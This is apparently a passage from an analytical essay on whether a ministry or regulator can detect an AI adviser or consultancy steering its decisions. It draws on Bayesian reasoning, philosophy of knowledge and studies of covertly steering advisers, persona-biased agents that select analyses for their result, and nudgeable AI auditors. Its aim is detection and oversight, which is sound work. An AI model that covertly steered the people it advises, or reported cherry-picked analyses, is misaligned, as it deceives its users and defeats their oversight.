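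The few experiments on groups don't settle which is more likely. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues (2023) had individuals and groups use an AI model to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The groups relied on the model more than the individuals did, whether or not it was right, though they were also more confident when they overruled a wrong recommendation. Discussion evidently isn't a dependable safeguard, at least among volunteers who weren't trained in the task and weren't acting for an institution.

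Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more encouraging result in *Science* in 2024. Small groups in Britain gave their opinions on divisive political questions, an AI system drafted a statement for the whole group, and the members criticised the draft before the system revised it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. The system was in effect writing the group's account of its own views, and it wasn't designed to promote any particular policy. The experiment didn't test whether members would have noticed if it had been, which is the question that matters for a ministry.

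*Consistent but Biased* (2026) varies the leadership of a panel made up entirely of AI agents. The panel considered 20 clinical cases. A neurologist agent raised warning flags, and a chair agent ruled on them and decided whether to operate immediately. The chair's instructions made it autocratic, avoidant, consultative or neutral. The study concludes that giving the chair a persona makes the panel's decisions more consistent but biased. A hospital that checked only whether its panel gave the same answer each time could easily mistake the added consistency for an improvement.

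## Whether an institution can find out from the inside

A ministry that suspects its adviser of steering it will probably start by asking the officials who work with the adviser. Their answers are evidence only if officials with a steering adviser would answer differently from officials with an honest one. Let $S$ mean that the adviser steers the ministry and $F$ that its officials feel free. By Bayes' rule,

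$$\frac{P(S \mid F)}{P(\text{not } S \mid F)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(\text{not } S)} \times \frac{P(F \mid S)}{P(F \mid \text{not } S)}$$

Only the last fraction depends on the feeling. If steered and unsteered officials are equally likely to feel free, the fraction equals 1, and the feeling is no evidence, however strong it is. If a designer made officials feel freer than usual, perhaps by flattering them, the fraction would be above 1, and feeling free would be a reason to suspect steering.

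Nobody seems to have measured this fraction for an institution. The closest figures come from the preprint by Sabour and colleagues, in which people received financial advice from either a neutral AI adviser or one that secretly promoted a worse option. The last column below starts from an even chance that the adviser is the one promoting the worse option.

| What the person did | Steering adviser | Neutral adviser | Chance that the adviser is steering |
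|---|---|---|---|
| Called the adviser helpful | 86.8% | 97.5% | 47% |
| Didn't call it helpful | 13.2% | 2.5% | 84% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive, unprompted | 13.2% | 0% | 100%, at face value |
| Mentioned no such signs | 86.8% | 100% | 46% |

Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that an adviser is steering them, and then finds it helpful, should still put the chance at about 47%. For emotional problems, where 86.4% called the steering adviser helpful and 87.1% the neutral one, the estimate would barely change.

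Unprompted remarks about hidden motives are much stronger evidence, but most steered people never made one. The 0% is also uncertain, because each group had only about 40 people. If one in 40 users of an honest adviser made such a remark, a group of 40 would still produce none about a third of the time. At that rate, a remark would raise a 50% suspicion to 84%, but a 10% suspicion to only 37%.

One advantage an institution has over a lone customer is that it can pool its members' doubts. If each of five commissioners independently has a 13.2% chance of noticing something, there is about an even chance that at least one of them will. But whoever notices has to speak up, and the others have to take the doubt seriously, which SOE's staff failed to do with the missing security checks.

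Helpfulness is only a proxy for felt freedom, since a commissioner can find a pushy adviser useful or feel perfectly free to ignore a useless one. The farming trial measured felt freedom more directly by asking analysts whose recommendation it was. OBOZ.UA reports that their answers had little to do with how far the agent had swayed them, which suggests a fraction near 1.

### If one designer controlled everything

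In the worst case, a designer controls everything the officials could consult, including the auditors, the newspapers and the telephone lines, and makes it all look exactly as it would if nobody were steering. The last fraction is then 1 for every possible piece of evidence, so a ministry that starts out thinking there is a 50% chance it is being steered will still think so after ten years of inquiries.

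Descartes imagined something similar in 1641, when he supposed that a powerful demon was deceiving him about everything he saw. Applied to a health ministry, the modern form of the argument runs roughly like this:

1. If the ministry knows that its insulin pumps prevent emergencies, it can also know that it isn't the victim of a perfect fraud in which the pumps do nothing.
2. It can't know that, because the fraud would look exactly like success.
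3. So it doesn't know that its pumps prevent emergencies.

G. E. Moore replied to this kind of argument that he was more certain of having hands than of any philosophical premise that implied he might not. His reply is reasonable about hands but less reassuring for a ministry, since the Abwehr's officers could have said the same about the loyalty of their agent Garbo, who was working for Britain.

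Fred Dretske rejected the first premise. In his 1970 example, a visitor to a zoo can know that the animals in front of her are zebras without knowing that they aren't cleverly painted mules. Later versions hold that she has to rule out only the relevant alternatives, and painted mules become relevant if the zoo has a history of fraud. Similarly, a ministry doesn't have to rule out a demon, but it does have to rule out steering if the manufacturer pays the consultancy that writes the briefings.

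Externalists about knowledge hold that if the ministry's sources are reliable, it knows that its pumps work, even though it would feel just as sure if the sources were unreliable. They may well be right, but this doesn't help officials find out whether their sources are reliable. Other philosophers argue that an ordinary world explains our experience better than a deceiving demon does. A ministry can reason this way too, but the best explanation isn't always innocent. Five suspiciously similar reports may be best explained by one person having written them all.

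These replies defend ordinary knowledge against demons better than they defend a ministry against its consultancy. But a consultancy is much less powerful than a demon. It must pay for every source it controls, keep their stories consistent and guess which ones the ministry will consult. Officials also talk to relatives with diabetes, and if the pumps leak, patients will turn up in emergency departments whatever the briefing said.

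Suppose a designer controls nine of the ten sources a ministry could ask, and the tenth is honest. If the ministry picks one at random, it has a 10% chance of reaching the honest source, and if it picks five, the chance is 50%. The designer would have to be very confident to rely on those odds. But if the honest source is among the five, it will disagree with the other four, and the officials might dismiss it as the unreliable one.

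### Varying the adviser's aim

The ministry could copy the farming trial by giving several officials the same task, secretly instructing their AI advisers to favour different options, and counting how often the officials' decisions follow the advice. Herdağdelen and colleagues found their 72-point effect this way.

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents by changing one cue at a time and measuring how their behaviour shifts. When a note in an agent's memory named a preferred publisher, that publisher appeared among the first three citations in 33 to 39 more answers per 100. For right-leaning publishers, the share rose from 8% to 58% with GPT-6 Luna and from 24% to 78% with GPT-6 Astra.

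The result depended on what the auditor counted. Claude models already cited most of the available sources, so they mainly moved the preferred publisher up the list. Its appearances anywhere in their answers rose by at most 16 points, while its appearances in first place rose by 10 to 54 points. An auditor who checked only whether the publisher was cited would have missed most of that change.

This check can show how steerable the ministry is, which is what Pettit would want to know. It can't show whether a consultancy is steering the ministry now, because the ministry can't randomly assign a consultancy's aims. The check also needs many comparable decisions. Ten in each group would usually be enough to detect an effect as large as the farming trial's, but detecting a difference between 60% and 40% takes about 95 in each group. A regulator that hears a dozen applications a year would need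 about 16 years to detect that smaller difference.

### Writing a view down first

Commissioners could write down and seal their views before they read the briefing. This may not protect them much, since analysts in the farming trial who had already taken a side usually switched when the agent disagreed. But it would leave a record of what they thought beforehand. If the sealed notes favour a hospital trial by two to one and the minutes show a unanimous vote for a licence, somebody can ask what changed. One such case is weak evidence that the commissioners were steered, because they may simply have learned something. The evidence would be much stronger if their views moved towards the consultancy's client in nearly every case for years, including cases where the client turned out to be wrong.

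An institution can also fix its method in advance. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) tests this on an AI agent analysing medical data about a harmful exposure. The agent could hide some of the harm by adjusting for things that happened after the exposure, such as follow-up visits and medication. When the exposure was described as alcohol, which people expect to be harmful, the agent always concluded that it was. When the framing made harm unexpected, the agent reached that conclusion 88 percentage points less often on the same evidence. The gap fell to 72 points when the instructions asked for the total effect, and to 54 when they also pointed out which measures came after the exposure.

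Whoever does the analysis also has to follow the plan. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, compared the number of statistical models that researchers' plans implied with the number actually run. Human teams ran 1.8 times as many as planned, and Claude Code ran 2.6 times as many. Running extra models can be thorough, but it also gives the analyst more results to choose from.

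### Hearing the best case for the other option

IT之家 reports that Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents present the strongest arguments for both options, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. Their trial had each agent favor one option in every choice, so it didn't test the first suggestion.

Older experiments on people support something similar. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty studies on both sides of the question. Telling them to be objective didn't stop them from favouring the studies that supported their own view. Asking them whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result worked much better. A regulator could put that question on the form its commissioners fill in.

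Groups can appoint a devil's advocate. David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan found in 1986 that groups made better recommendations on a business case when some members had to attack the proposal than when everyone sought consensus. But the consensus groups were more satisfied and accepted their decisions more readily. An institution that chose between these procedures by asking members how they felt would have chosen the one that led to worse recommendations.

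An appointed devil's advocate is also a weak substitute for someone who really disagrees. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that real dissenters prompted better thinking than people playing the role, and Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found in 2002 that real disagreement did more than the appointed kind to stop groups from looking only for supporting information. None of these experiments included a designer who had chosen what the group read. A devil's advocate with only the consultancy's briefing can question its conclusions, but may never learn about the ten missing studies.

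A rival consultancy could find those studies if it had a reason to look. It would also have its own aim, so the ministry should want the two to disagree about the purchase rather than just compete for the contract.

### Reports that don't share an origin

The ministry could ask several analysts to work separately and see whether they agree, but *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) shows why agreement can mislead. When the researchers switched from Claude agents to Codex agents for one question about trading volume, the range of the middle half of the estimates fell from 10.7 to 1.7 percentage points a year. All but one of the Codex agents had measured volume in the same way, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were more reliable. The exception measured it in dollars and got 5.8% a year, close to the 6.1% typical of Claude agents that also used dollars.

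Letting analysts see each other's work doesn't solve this either. Agents who saw one another's conclusions did converge, but *When AI Analysts Disagree* attributes this to agreement on "whom to copy". So a ministry that wants independent opinions should collect them before the analysts see each other's work. If the analysts chose the same measure, the ministry should also check whether they did so for their own reasons or because they had the same training.

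### What outside reviewers miss

An institution might try to protect itself by sending the consultancy's analysis to outside experts. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether reviewers can recognise an analysis that someone chose for its result. They gave AI agents data on four disputed questions, including whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. They assigned each agent one of two opposing beliefs in a short paragraph and told all of them to be rigorous. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then picked one to report.

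In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly the same results. Their results then diverged because each agent used its earlier results to decide what to try next. When a simple model suggested that immigration slightly lowered support for welfare, an anti-immigration agent treated this as a consistent pattern, while a pro-immigration agent blamed differences between countries and tried another model. The agents' final choices widened the gap further. On immigration, the gap was 72% as large as the one between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same data. Shuffling the data to remove any real relationship shrank the gap but did not close it.

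Reviewers read a summary like those in published papers and judged whether the analysis had an error serious enough to make its estimate untrustworthy. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 analyses (86%), with similar rates for the two sides. Miao and colleagues also sent each of 40 analyses to three people with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field, and in 31 cases (78%) at least two of the three passed it. The human reviewers agreed only weakly with one another.

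The reviewers may have done their job well. They had to judge whether one analysis was acceptable, and it usually was, but they couldn't see the 99 the agent had left out. Each agent takes about 15 minutes and costs about $1.68, so a consultancy could easily afford to search this way.

Miao and colleagues propose a check that compares the reported result with the other results an analyst could have reported. They have AI agents with different beliefs run many analyses, keep those that pass review, and calculate an *m-value*:

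$$m = 2 \times \min\{P(T \le t_0),\; P(T \ge t_0)\}$$

Here $t_0$ is the reported result and $T$ is the result of an analysis drawn at random from those that passed. If 1,000 analyses of a pump pass review and only 15 are at least as favourable as the consultancy's, then $m = 0.03$. A p-value measures how unusual a result would be across different samples, while an m-value measures how unusual it is across different ways of analysing the same sample. In the immigration study, one human team's result was highly significant by the usual test but had an m-value of 0.03. Of the statistically significant human results, 40% had m-values below 0.05.

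The comparison cost about $100 for the whole question, so a ministry that had the data could afford it. But an unusual analysis can be the best one. If 950 analysts make the same mistake, the 50 who avoid it will have low m-values. A low m-value is a reason to ask the consultancy why it chose this analysis, and a good answer should resolve the concern.

The agents' bias also seems to vary with the model and the instructions. Alizadeh and colleagues ran newer versions of Claude Code and Codex on the immigration question, without making them search through 100 models, and found that an assigned belief changed their methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts. A direct instruction to look for supporting results changed the verdict. The share of Claude Code runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, while the estimates stayed almost the same, because Claude Code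 left out the rule for turning estimates into a verdict. An official could detect this omission by applying the rule herself.

*Inference after coding agents* (2026) also finds the latest agents harder to steer with a persona. One agent with a pro-immigration persona reported the most clearly negative of the six estimates it had tried. Picking the clearest of six still exaggerates the evidence, and correcting for that raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030.

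More reviewers would help, since they notice different things. In 41 of the 55 findings that a different analytical choice would have affected in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), only one analyst identified the problem. But most objections probably wouldn't change the conclusions much. When a medical expert examined ten of the most serious-looking cases, seven only slightly qualified the original conclusions, and in two others the alternative was probably worse than the original analysis. Officials who hear many weak objections may stop listening and miss a serious one.

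### Who audits the auditor

Somebody also has to design these checks by choosing the auditor, picking the decisions to sample and defining what counts as a serious omission. A second auditor could check the first, but somebody has to choose the second one too.

Giving the job to an AI system doesn't end the regress. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, 2026) adapted a decision task designed for people to test leading language models, and PsyPost reported the result under the title *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*. A consultancy that knew which model would audit its briefing could tailor the briefing to that model.

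The best reply is that the ministry needs several checks that would be hard for one designer to control jointly, not an auditor who is beyond anyone's influence. If a designer has a 20% chance of controlling each of three independent checks, it has only a 0.8% chance of controlling all three. A statistician abroad, a patients' group and a rival manufacturer could each be biased, but it would be difficult to bias them all in the same direction without anyone finding out.

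This reply fails if the checks have something in common that a designer could control. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that the designer controls whoever appoints the auditors, and therefore every check. The chance that the designer controls all the checks is then about 5.8% with three checks and still 5% with ten. The ministry would gain more from letting parliament appoint one of the auditors than from hiring seven more itself.

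Independent auditors also achieve little if their reports all go to one official who has a reason to suppress them. A designer who knows in advance which decisions the auditors will sample can behave well on those and slant the rest, so the ministry should choose the sample late and at random.

The reply fails most completely when the designer has shaped the standards the institution uses to judge the results. An honest auditor could tell the pump regulator's commissioners that they never order hospital trials, but after fifteen years of training courses that present ordering trials as timid, they would take this as praise. A foreign regulator whose staff never took the courses might persuade them that something is wrong, but only if they don't consider its staff timid too.
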